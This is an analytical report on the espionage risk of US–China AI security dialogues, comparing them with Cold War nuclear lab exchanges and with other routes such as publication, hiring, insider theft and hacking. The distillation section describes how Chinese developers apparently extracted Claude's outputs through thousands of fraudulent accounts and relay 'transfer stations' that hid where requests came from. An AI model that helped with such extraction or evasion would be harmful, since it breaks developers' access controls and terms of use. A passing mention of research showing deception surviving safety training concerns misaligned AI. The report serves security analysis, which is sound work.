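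Starting in 2004, Hecker tried to revive the exchange. The Chinese general in charge of the weapons programme asked for a letter stating that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not "beneficial", and neither it nor the Obama administration ever put both words in writing. Hecker also learned that the Cox Report had humiliated the Chinese scientists, whose relatives now thought they had copied their bombs from the Americans.

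Civilian institutes kept working together on nuclear security, and Hecker later met many of the same Chinese scientists through Stanford University. But the United States lost most of its access to China's weapons laboratories just as they were being rebuilt. The Chinese academy kept working with Russia's weapons institutes, as it had since about 1992, but Hecker found little sign that they discussed the safety and security topics that interested the Americans.

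### Locks that rivals can share

Some safety knowledge is worth giving to an enemy. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that stops anyone without the right code from setting off a nuclear weapon. The United States began fitting PALs to weapons in Europe in the early 1960s and wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks, because a rogue Soviet officer with a working bomb could have endangered the United States too.

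Bucknall and colleagues note that early permissive action links (PALs) were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapon. The main idea was a coded switch in the circuit that arms the bomb. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962. A Soviet engineer who heard the idea could have built a version for Soviet bombs without learning how an American one worked.

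Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, developed this into a general argument in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). When a safety device is simple, one country can share the basic idea and let the other do the engineering. Complex devices depend on tacit knowledge, so engineers from both countries have to work closely together, and it becomes hard to explain the device without explaining the weapon. For example, later PALs sat deep inside the bomb to stop a thief from bypassing them, so advice on how to fit one would involve the bomb's design.

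Hecker says he and his colleagues suspected that Chinese weapons weren't "one-point safe". A weapon is one-point safe if an accident that sets off its explosive at a single point won't cause a significant nuclear blast. This depends on the bomb's design, so American and Chinese scientists could hardly have worked on it together without discussing weapon designs. Both sides were interested, but they never got that far.

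Governments may refuse to share even simple technology. During Agnew's 1982 visit, the Chinese asked for help with PALs, and he passed on the request. The Department of Energy refused, citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The legal argument looks weak, because the treaty's ban on assistance is meant to prevent new nuclear powers, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. By 1994, Los Alamos suspected that China had got help from Russia instead.

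Ding's distinction applies fairly well to AI. The advice that a laboratory should be able to shut down all its running models within a minute resembles an early permissive action link (PAL), because any competent engineer can follow it without seeing someone else's system. Safety training that also makes models much more capable, such as RLHF, is more like the later PALs.

### The Corson panel

By the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was building its weapons with American technology, some of it from universities. In August 1982, shortly before an optics conference opened in San Diego, the Pentagon objected to papers on the program, and the authors withdrew about 100 of them.

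By then the National Academy of Sciences had asked a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to decide whether open scientific communication was harming national security and whether tighter controls would do more good than harm. The panel included academics and people with experience in defence and industry. Intelligence agencies briefed it, partly in classified sessions, so it had better evidence than outsiders usually get.

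That May, Admiral Bobby Inman, the deputy director of the CIA, told Congress that Soviet and East European intelligence services had obtained about 70 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology that reached Moscow. Most of the rest came from legal purchases and open publications, and only a small percentage from direct exchanges between scientists and students. These were rough estimates, probably more accurate for documents and machines than for ideas. But Inman had spent that year warning scientists about leaks, so he had no obvious reason to understate scientists' role in them.

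*Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) accepted that the Soviet Union had gained a lot from Western technology, but found that open scientific communication accounted for very little of the loss and posed no material near-term military danger compared with other routes. It recommended "security by accomplishment", which meant staying ahead through good research rather than keeping research secret. Panofsky made almost the same argument against the Cox Report in 1999.

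President Reagan largely adopted this view in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive says that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and that if national security requires control of federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government should classify it. The administration still worried about spies, and that same month it published an intelligence report describing Soviet intelligence collection at universities and conferences. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in 2001, and it still underlies many current research-security rules.

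### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Corson panel would have allowed restrictions on university research in a technology that met all four of these conditions. The field had to be moving fast, with little time between a discovery and its use. The technology had to have direct military uses, or be dual-use and involve production techniques. Sharing it had to offer the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit. And the United States had to be the only source, or share the knowledge only with friendly countries that guarded it equally well.

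AI clearly meets the first two conditions, and some AI capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, probably meet the third. Most of what people discuss at AI dialogues fails the fourth, because Chinese laboratories build strong models and publish many of them. The methods behind an unreleased American model might meet all four. The panel's reasoning therefore supports open talks about published safety research, but it doesn't justify letting engineers describe recent training runs.

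The directive has a similar limit. It defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and it expressly excludes proprietary research and industrial development. When the panel was writing, universities did much of the research that worried the government. Companies now hold most of the sensitive knowledge about advanced AI, so Inman's small percentage does not apply to a meeting that their staff attend.

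Nuclear scientists also had clearer rules. The government owned the secrets, marked them as classified, and decided who could see them. A Los Alamos physicist in Beijing knew that a particular number was classified and that revealing it was a crime. AI companies set their own rules, and two companies may treat the same fact differently. No group of officials approves each topic at a Track II dialogue on AI, and most participants don't have to meet with a counterintelligence officer when they get home. The laboratory exchange's record, to the extent that it was good, came with protections that AI dialogues mostly lack.

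Secrets also lose value at different rates. The W-88 was about 30 years old in 1999, yet the theft of its design still caused a national scandal. Many AI training methods lose most of their value within a year or two, as competitors discover them or find something better, so an old leak of these methods is much less serious.

A leak from an AI dialogue may be more serious than one from the nuclear exchanges, because an AI engineer doesn't need a test site. Panofsky reassured his readers that a stolen warhead design would be of little use without nuclear tests, which are expensive, easy to detect and now banned by a treaty that China has signed. An engineer who hears a useful training tip at dinner can try it the next morning without anyone outside the company knowing.

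## How meetings compare with publication, theft and other routes

A dialogue adds to the danger only if a rival can learn something there that it couldn't learn more easily elsewhere. A training tip revealed at dinner does little harm if the listener's company would have had it within a month anyway. Chinese developers read American papers, query American models and hire people who have worked in American laboratories, and some have been accused of copying American work on a scale no meeting could match.

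### Papers, conferences and released models

The easiest route is to read published research. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, accepted 5,290 of more than 21,000 submissions in 2025, and anyone can download the accepted papers. The known output of the security dialogues is much smaller and consists mostly of definitions and war games.

Many of these papers have authors in both countries. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans, although Americans still write most of their safety papers without foreign co-authors. Co-authors share drafts, code and failed experiments for months, so they have far more time to pass on know-how than delegations at a meeting do.

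Some of the benefit has gone to the United States. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, a way of connecting a neural network's layers so that it still trains well when it is very deep. Nearly every large language model now uses a version of this method.

Conferences also let outsiders talk to company researchers. At poster sessions, these researchers stand beside their work for hours and answer questions from anyone who walks up, and in the evening their companies hold parties to attract recruits. A competitor or an intelligence officer needs only a ticket to attend, whereas the convenor of a Track II dialogue at least knows who is coming.

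Open release gives away the most, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can study the model, alter it and strip out its safeguards. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, but the strongest American models remain closed, and Chinese companies publish more of theirs. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that four of the five most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in early September were Chinese. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and not every model on it is open. Still, an American can learn more about what a published Chinese model can do by downloading it than by flying to a meeting in Shanghai.

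A model's weights show what it can do, but not what data it was trained on or how many approaches the team abandoned.

### People who change jobs

California courts refuse to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so an engineer can move directly from one AI company to another. The engineer must not take documents or reveal trade secrets, but will still remember which approach worked.

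Some of these moves cross the Pacific. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, became chief AI scientist of the Chinese company Tencent in December 2025. Nothing suggests that Yao took anything confidential, and there was no need to, because an experienced hire brings years of judgement and can keep answering colleagues' questions. But such hires are expensive, and most elite Chinese researchers in America are reluctant to leave.

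Some people in Washington also see a threat in the Chinese researchers who stay in America. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) told a House committee that about 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China. Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, argued that China's intelligence law leaves these researchers little choice but to obey Beijing. That overstates what the law can do to someone who lives and works in California, and a first degree is no evidence of disloyalty. But the figure does show how many ordinary friendships already connect the two countries' laboratories, and a few dozen dialogue participants add very little contact to those.

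### Distillation

Distillation needs no personal contact. A company opens accounts with an American developer, asks the developer's model a huge number of carefully chosen questions, and trains its own model on the answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of use.

The most detailed evidence is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers.

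| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the questions sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and Claude's grades for other answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use and operating a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

DeepSeek used its accounts to ask Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which gives another model worked examples to learn from. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and request data. Some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

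Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek pulling large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface in 2024, according to Just Security. In February 2026, OpenAI told Congress that Chinese companies were running "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" against its models.

The US government then took up the complaint. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports an accusation the White House made in April. In July Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, said that Moonshot had tried to steal proprietary functions from Anthropic's Fable model, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

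The three agencies' advisory of 8 September listed the American models that each of the six accused Chinese firms had targeted. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these firms build models. They also said DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost left out the data it had obtained through distillation. The agencies said the firms used resellers and a grey market of relays known as "transfer stations" to hide where their requests came from.

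China's commerce ministry replied the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry rejected the charges as groundless, called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused Washington of wanting a monopoly on computing power and data, and threatened countermeasures. In July the ministry had said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms* (2026). Chen and Li objected that the advisory contained no evidence.

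The objection about evidence is partly fair. Anthropic has published totals and explained how it identified the companies, but it hasn't released the underlying records, so outsiders largely have to trust its account. The charge of double standards is weaker, because DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly permits distillation, while Anthropic forbids it and doesn't serve China. The ministry's two main answers are also hard to reconcile, because it calls the accusation groundless while defending the practice as normal.

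Nobody has publicly measured how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that Anthropic's figures don't show how widespread the practice is across China. Mahmood argues that the steady gap of about seven months between the best American and Chinese models is what copying would produce. But a shortage of chips in China could also produce a steady gap.

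The events of November 2026 are better evidence, though still ambiguous. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying Chinese releases such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. New American limits on Chinese use of overseas data centres were also constraining the same companies, and these may matter more. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

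Whatever its exact contribution, distillation moves far more information than a dialogue could. At one useful answer a minute, a dialogue with a 16-hour programme would produce fewer than a thousand answers. Matching the number of exchanges Anthropic counted would take about 17,000 such dialogues.

But distillation only copies what a released model does. It doesn't reveal how the company guards its weights. Nor does it reveal what the company's next model can do, because nobody can distil a model they can't query. That may be why a Chinese participant in Singapore had to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos.

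### Insider theft

The best-documented theft of AI secrets didn't involve a dialogue. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then began founding his own. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that Ding told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate the system.

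In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft counts stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The State Department later sanctioned his business network, and Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

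People who cite the case often make it sound more like espionage than the evidence supports. Before the partial acquittal, Mahmood testified that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had set off the thefts. The Justice Department release that Mahmood cites for this mentions no such encounter, though it says Ding applied to a government talent plan in Shanghai. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence at trial that Ding had forwarded the files to anyone.

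Judge Chhabria found Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding still took more technical detail than anyone could recite in two days of talks. But having the plans for a supercomputer does not mean having a team that can build one, and the judge also found that Ding had never built a product from the documents. His lawyers cited that finding when they asked for home confinement, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

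### Computer intrusion

A hacker who reaches the right server can steal the model's weights. Mahmood points out that engineers still have to apply stolen training secrets, whereas stolen weights are usable at once. Anthropic's security chief said in 2023 that protecting the weights, "that one file", took up almost half of the job.

It is hard to tell how often such thefts succeed. Mahmood cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI in which insiders said they believed that foreign states regularly steal the weights of leading models, but this is unconfirmed. Attempts are easier to document. In October 2024, OpenAI disclosed that a suspected Chinese group had sent OpenAI employees personalised, deceptive emails.

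American protection of AI is patchy. Defense One reported in July 2026 that the White House had told national security agencies to help safeguard advanced AI, but hadn't set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it had ordered for quantum computing.

Breaking into a well-defended company's systems takes skill and may fail, but a meeting can make it a little easier. A phishing email to a particular engineer is more convincing if the attacker knows what the engineer is working on and which colleague might plausibly have sent it. A delegate could reveal both over lunch without saying anything secret.

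### A test for a single fact

The other routes matter because they determine how much of a leaked fact's value the rival would have missed without the leak. A simple formula puts this together:

expected loss = chance of disclosure × value of the fact × share of that value unavailable elsewhere

The numbers in the two cases below are invented. They illustrate the method and aren't estimates.

The first case is the published finding that deception can survive safety training. A participant will very probably mention it (a 90 per cent chance). Suppose a Chinese laboratory would have to spend $2 million to discover it from scratch. Because the paper is free online, hearing about it at a meeting saves only a little reading, worth perhaps 0.1 per cent of that sum.

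In the second case, an engineer knows an unpublished training method that would be worth $100 million to a rival, and the chance that it slips out is 2 per cent. Suppose the method gives its owner a 12-month lead, with the value spread evenly over the year. There is an even chance that a new paper or a departing employee would bring the method to the rival after three months anyway. In that case, the rival gains only three months from the leak, which costs the owner a quarter of the value. If the rival wouldn't otherwise have learned the method that year, the leak costs all of it. On average, a leak would therefore cost 62.5 per cent of the value.

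| Invented figures | Published finding | Unpublished method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disclosure | 90% | 2% |
| Value of the fact | $2 million | $100 million |
| Share unavailable elsewhere | 0.1% | 62.5% |
| Expected loss | $1,800 | $1.25 million |

The participants are 45 times less likely to disclose the method, but it still accounts for about 700 times as much expected loss. Its expected loss would remain the larger one until the chance of disclosure fell below about one in 35,000.

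Small changes in circumstances greatly affect the expected loss. If nobody in the delegation knows the method, the chance of disclosure is zero, so a meeting of retired officials carries a very low risk of this kind of loss. If a competitor published something similar last month, the share unavailable elsewhere might drop to 5 per cent and the expected loss to $100,000. Repeated meetings raise the risk. A 2 per cent chance per round becomes about a 25 per cent chance over 14 rounds, if the risk is the same in each round and independent of the others.

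The formula is limited because nobody knows the chance of disclosure, and a leak will usually reveal only part of a method. It also estimates only the loss, which a government would have to weigh against what its own delegation learned.

### "It is all published anyway"

Defenders of the dialogues can argue that everything discussed there is already public, and this seems to be right for most of what participants say. It resembles the Corson panel's 1982 finding that open science accounted for little of what the Soviet Union gained. But much of what the leading AI companies know is now unpublished.

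OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described the mix of text it was trained on. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. Developers also conceal some of their released models' output. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes changes that Anthropic made by October 2026 to keep customers from extracting its models' reasoning. While Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, its staff and selected partners knew things about the model that nobody else could check.

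Even full publication can leave out knowledge needed to make a method work. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser in the early 1970s. None succeeded using published papers alone, and all those that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had a working laser.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about the bomb in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). American weapons designers told them that the work depended on judgement, which newcomers acquired over years of working with experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared how long countries took to build their first bombs. The Soviet Union had detailed information from Klaus Fuchs and still needed four years after Hiroshima, longer than Los Alamos had needed to design the bomb. Britain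 had sent scientists to Los Alamos, yet it took more than five years from its decision to build a bomb to its first test. A shortage of uranium and plutonium also caused delays, so these times don't reflect only the difficulty of designing a bomb.

AI engineers rely on this sort of judgement too. When Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3, its researchers published their logbook, which is unusual. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. When the training became unstable, the team went back to an earlier saved copy and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. Someone who has been through that will recognise trouble earlier next time. The logbook also shows that people can write down more of this experience than they usually do.

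So not everything is public, but tacit knowledge is a weaker argument against dialogues than it first appears. Collins's laser builders often needed repeated visits, and the weapons designers needed years. Hiring someone or doing research together is a much better way to learn a craft than two days of panels and dinners.

A dinner is good for passing on facts that are easy to state but that nobody has written down. "We spent four months on that and it never worked" takes a few seconds to say, and a rival who believes the remark can skip those four months of work. Papers seldom report such failures, and distillation can't recover them. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 was an exception, with a section on two approaches that hadn't worked.

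### What the cryptography announcement revealed

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

A Chinese laboratory could still learn from the statement that the weaknesses exist and that today's best AI models can find them. Because two companies made the discovery separately, it probably didn't depend on one team's luck. The companies also said the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, aren't affected, so nobody needs to search there. The Financial Times then reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, which narrows the search further.

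In another invented example, a laboratory is considering a $20 million search for a result that would be worth $200 million. It thinks the search has a 5 per cent chance of success, which makes the expected return $10 million, so it doesn't go ahead. It then reads that two other companies have succeeded. The report contains none of the mathematics, but the laboratory raises its estimate to 40 per cent. The expected return is now $80 million, so it starts the search.

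On 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. A careful reader in Beijing could have guessed from this precaution that something had happened, three days before the companies said so.

AI developers may have reacted to each other in this way before. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI showed that the model did better with more training and more time to think, but gave few details of the method. Four months later DeepSeek published a comparable model and its method. DeepSeek may have started before OpenAI's announcement, and American officials say distillation helped, so the hint can't be the whole explanation.

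Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their result on purpose, and it reached defenders at the same time as attackers. Suppose instead that an engineer who knew of the discovery had told a Chinese colleague over dinner in November that it might be wise to change encryption soon. Only the people at that table would have heard the hint, and the colleague's government would have had several weeks' start on everyone else. In terms of the formula, almost all of the hint's value would have been unavailable elsewhere in November, but by the evening of 5 December the same remark would have had almost no value.

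### Where a meeting is a serious route

| Kind of fact | Best alternative route | Is a meeting a serious route? |
|---|---|---|
| Published research and official policy | Reading | No |
| What a released model can do | Using or distilling it | No |
| Weights, code and chip designs | Insider theft or intrusion | No, though it may help a thief pick a target |
| Hands-on engineering skill | Hiring or joint research | Rarely, because two days is too short |
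| What an unreleased model can do | An insider | Yes |
| Which training approaches failed | Former staff, and a few papers | Yes |
| How a company guards its weights or spots misuse | An insider or an intrusion | Yes |
| How officials would react in a crisis | Conventional spying | Yes, and often that is the purpose |

The dangerous rows all contain facts that a person can give away in a sentence, often without noticing, and that would otherwise take an insider to obtain. The bulkier secrets, which cause most of the alarm in Washington, are hard to convey in conversation.

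The three technical rows marked "yes" also apply only if a participant has current knowledge of a leading laboratory, which retired officials rarely have. A dialogue between working AI scientists carries a risk on all three, and the risk grows as companies publish less, because a larger share of what the scientists know is unavailable elsewhere.

The risk also depends on what the rival already has. An intelligence service with a source inside an American laboratory would get these facts sooner and in more detail from that source. A casual remark at a dialogue would still help the service check whether the source was telling the truth.

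## What government research-security guidance asks of participants

Participants in a dialogue can give away the facts most at risk in a single sentence, so protecting those facts depends heavily on how well participants prepare. Several governments publish travel advice for academics, and most of it would also suit a delegate to an AI dialogue. But the binding American rules apply mainly to universities that receive large government grants.

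### The American programme rules

In National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), signed on 14 January 2021, President Trump told funding agencies to require a security programme from any institution that receives more than $50 million a year in federal science money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025), Congress has never defined research security in law, so the working definition comes from White House guidance on the memorandum. That definition covers misappropriation of research that harms national or economic security, related breaches of research integrity, and interference by foreign governments.

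Three years later, President Biden's science adviser set out the details in *Guidelines for Research Security Programs at Covered Institutions* (Prabhakar, 2024). The guidelines limited the requirement to universities, federally funded research centres and non-profit research institutions above the $50 million threshold. Each institution must certify to its funders that it has a cybersecurity programme, trains its researchers in research security, and teaches export-control rules to those who work with controlled technology.

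The fourth requirement, on foreign travel, is the most relevant to dialogues and is surprisingly light. Researchers who go abroad for work, including to conferences, must take a travel security course at least once every six years. Their institution must record trips only for researchers on awards that a funding agency considers risky enough. A professor could therefore take the course once and attend five annual dialogues in Beijing before repeating it.

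The deadlines are confusing because they vary by agency. Prabhakar gave the agencies about a year to put their policies into effect and gave institutions up to 18 months after that, which would make the last deadline January 2027. The law firm BakerHostetler, in *Are You Tracking the Right NSPM-33 Research Security Program Deadline*, warns universities not to rely on the commonly cited date of July 2026, because each agency's 18 months began when its own policy took effect. A policy that took effect in January 2025 would give a deadline of July 2026, while one that took effect in July 2025 would give a deadline in early 2027.

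Some agencies also fell behind. In September 2025, COGR, an association of research universities, listed the cybersecurity standards and the travel course as still pending. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced a policy, then withdrew it and promised updated guidance, according to UCSF's *Recession Notice re*. The Department of Agriculture announced a training requirement but set no agency-wide start date, so the University of Maine treats it as in force, according to its *Training for Research Security*.

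Training requirements are the furthest along. According to MIT's *NIH Research Security Training and Disclosures*, senior staff on NIH applications due on or after 25 May 2026 must have completed research security training in the previous 12 months.

### Advice for someone who receives an invitation

In a sheet that accompanied its August 2025 bulletin, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) lists common signs of a threat that anyone can look for. They include unsolicited offers of "paid international conference engagements" and invitations that come with unusually lucrative incentives or without a formal written agreement.

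These signs will produce many false alarms, because academic hosts worldwide pay for flights and hotels, and few dialogues ask guests to sign a contract. A paid invitation is a good reason to make a phone call, but not to assume that the host is a spy.

NCSC advises travellers to decide before a trip which parts of their research they won't discuss, to remove sensitive data and contacts from their devices, and to use a different phone and email account if they can. It also advises them to notice who wants to stay in touch.

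The bulletin's most useful warning for dialogue participants may be about expert networks, companies that find specialists for clients who want information that isn't public. In fiscal year 2023 some of these companies offered paid consultations to employees of American defence contractors who held security clearances, and occasionally supplied a list of questions. The companies were based in Britain, Germany, Canada and the United States as well as in China, so a Western address is little evidence that a company is legitimate. A South Korean consultancy that offered American chip experts more than $300 an hour turned out to be a front for China's army.

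### Britain's advice before, during and after a trip

The National Protective Security Authority's *Countries and Conferences* gives British academics a fuller checklist. Before travelling, they should ask whether they need their university's permission, whether a contract obliges them to tell an industrial partner, and whether they must declare any payment. They should also check that export controls allow them to present their work abroad. The booklet warns that customs officers in some countries can legally copy everything on a laptop, and suggests borrowing a clean one holding only what they need for the trip.

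At the conference, academics should answer probing questions with a "polite but firm refusal". They should take legal advice before signing anything connected with their attendance. They should also avoid plugging in USB sticks they are given, and shouldn't assume a hotel safe is secure.

There is much less advice on what to do after the trip. Travellers are asked to report anything unusual or suspicious to their head of department. This could miss elicitation almost entirely, because an academic who corrected a false figure over dinner may not have noticed anything suspicious. The American weapons laboratories handled this better in the 1990s, when counterintelligence staff questioned travellers after every trip to China, whether or not anything had seemed odd.

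The booklet is also out of date. It refers readers to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, which changed its name in 2020, and it doesn't mention AI. It predates the National Security Act 2023, under which a person in Britain can commit an offence by accepting money from a foreign intelligence service if they ought reasonably to know where it comes from. The advice about payments is therefore relevant to criminal law as well as university policy.

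In September 2026, MI5 gave British universities a more specific alert, about the China General Technology Research Institute. A university can check a name against its contracts in an afternoon, but an intelligence service can fund the next project under a different name.

### The European Union and Canada

The Council of the European Union adopted a non-binding recommendation on research security in May 2024. It asks member states to give universities advice and support, and asks funders and universities to judge the risks of each international project, on the principle that research should be as open as possible and as closed as necessary. It names no target countries, so much of the judgement falls to individual universities, and a small one may not have anybody who knows much about Chinese institutions.

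Canada's rules are firmer but cover fewer cases. Since May 2024, its main federal funders have refused grants for research that would advance listed sensitive fields, including AI, if any researcher involved is currently affiliated with or supported by one of about 100 named foreign institutions. This policy is easier to apply than the European approach, but it covers only grants, so a Canadian professor with no such ties could travel to a dialogue in Shanghai without being affected by it.

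### An AI researcher's trip to Beijing

Suppose a research centre at a Beijing university emails Ruth, who tests models for dangerous abilities at an American AI company. The centre invites her to a closed two-day meeting on AI evaluation and offers flights, a hotel and $4,000 for a short talk.

Ruth didn't ask for the invitation and it comes with a fee, so it matches NCSC's list. She looks up the American co-convenor's phone number herself, rather than using the one in the email, and calls to ask who suggested her, who else is coming and who is paying. The meeting turns out to be real, and the centre pays all its speakers. She declines the fee anyway and asks her company to buy the ticket. Zhang, the scientist in the Ministry of State Security's cautionary tale, answered questions partly because he felt he owed his hosts something.

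Ruth then asks her employer for approval, which David Zheng of GE Aviation never did before his lecture in Nanjing. A company lawyer reads her confidentiality agreement, checks whether the university is on an American restricted list, and looks at a form the host wants her to sign. The security team suggests sending someone from the policy department, who would know fewer secrets, but Ruth goes because the session needs someone who has run these tests.

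American and British advice both tell her to be clear about what she can discuss, but neither helps her decide what that includes for AI. Her company decides by asking whether a Chinese laboratory could easily learn the information elsewhere.

| Subject | Ruth may discuss | Ruth won't discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | The company's published reports | Unpublished scores, or how testers got the strongest answers |
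| New models | Anything the company has announced | Whether another model exists, or what it can do |
| Training | Published methods | Approaches that failed, or how long a run took |
| Security | The published security policy | Who can reach the weights, or which alarms failed |
| Colleagues | Authors of published papers | Who is unhappy, or what anyone is working on now |

The IT department lends her an encrypted laptop and phone with her slides, the agenda and a new email account on them. She doesn't log in to company systems from China, and she keeps both devices with her at dinner. When the host hands out USB sticks, she accepts one with thanks and later throws it away.

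On the first afternoon, a man remarks that a certain training run must have taken three to six months. Ruth recognises this as bracketing, an elicitation technique on the FBI's list, and gives her standard answer that she doesn't talk about training times. Over dinner, a professor asks which young people at her company do good work on evaluation. She offers to pass on a message, which is slightly awkward because the professor probably just wants workshop speakers.

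On the flight home she writes down who asked her what. The next day, her company's IT department wipes the devices, and its security officer goes through the notes with her, asking about all her conversations rather than only the suspicious ones. They find that three people asked about the same unreleased model.

Four months later, a London consultancy offers Ruth $400 for a one-hour call about trends in AI testing. She forwards the message to the security officer, who can report it to the local FBI office.

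All this might take the company a few working days. Ruth would then have a prepared answer to most of the dangerous questions, and somebody would find out afterwards if she had given a different one. The trip still wouldn't be safe, since she could get tired on the second evening and say too much.

### Participants whom the rules miss

Ruth's company took these precautions because it wanted to. The programme requirements under NSPM-33 don't cover it.

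| Participant | Covered by a required security programme? | Other duties |
|---|---|---|
| Professor at a large research university | Usually, if working on a federal award | Terms of the grant, university policy |
| Think-tank scholar | Rarely, because few think tanks get $50 million a year in federal research money | Employer's policy, if there is one |
| AI company researcher | No | Employment contract, trade-secret law |
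| Retired official | Not as a retired official | A lasting duty to protect classified information |

There are some exceptions. RAND is a think tank that runs federally funded research centres, which the programme rules can cover. Prabhakar also encouraged agencies to set similar requirements for other organisations that receive as much federal research money, and a few AI companies might eventually qualify. Anyone with a current security clearance has to report foreign travel, whoever employs them.

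Export-control law applies to everyone in the table, but it generally exempts published information and is much easier to apply to a chip design than to a remark. If an engineer says over lunch that a training method never worked, a lawyer might need some time to decide whether that was controlled technology, but the engineer has to decide during the conversation.

A deeper problem is that these rules mostly don't address the main danger in an AI dialogue, which is the disclosure of unpublished information. The Congressional Research Service explains that American research-security policy mostly addresses risky relationships and behaviour, while classification and export controls restrict information. That suits university research that scientists intend to publish anyway, where the concern is a hidden salary or a second laboratory. In an AI dialogue, the relationship is usually open, and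 the convenor has often published the list of participants. The rules leave the protection of unpublished information mostly to the employer.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, both published, deal with protecting model weights from theft. A California law in force since January 2026 also requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. Advice for employees travelling to a dialogue would more likely appear in a company's internal travel and confidentiality policies, which outsiders can't compare.

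Companies also see only their own part of a meeting. If the hosts ask guests from three laboratories the same question, each company's debrief will contain a single harmless-looking entry. The convenor could ask every delegate for a short list of the questions they heard and look for repeats.

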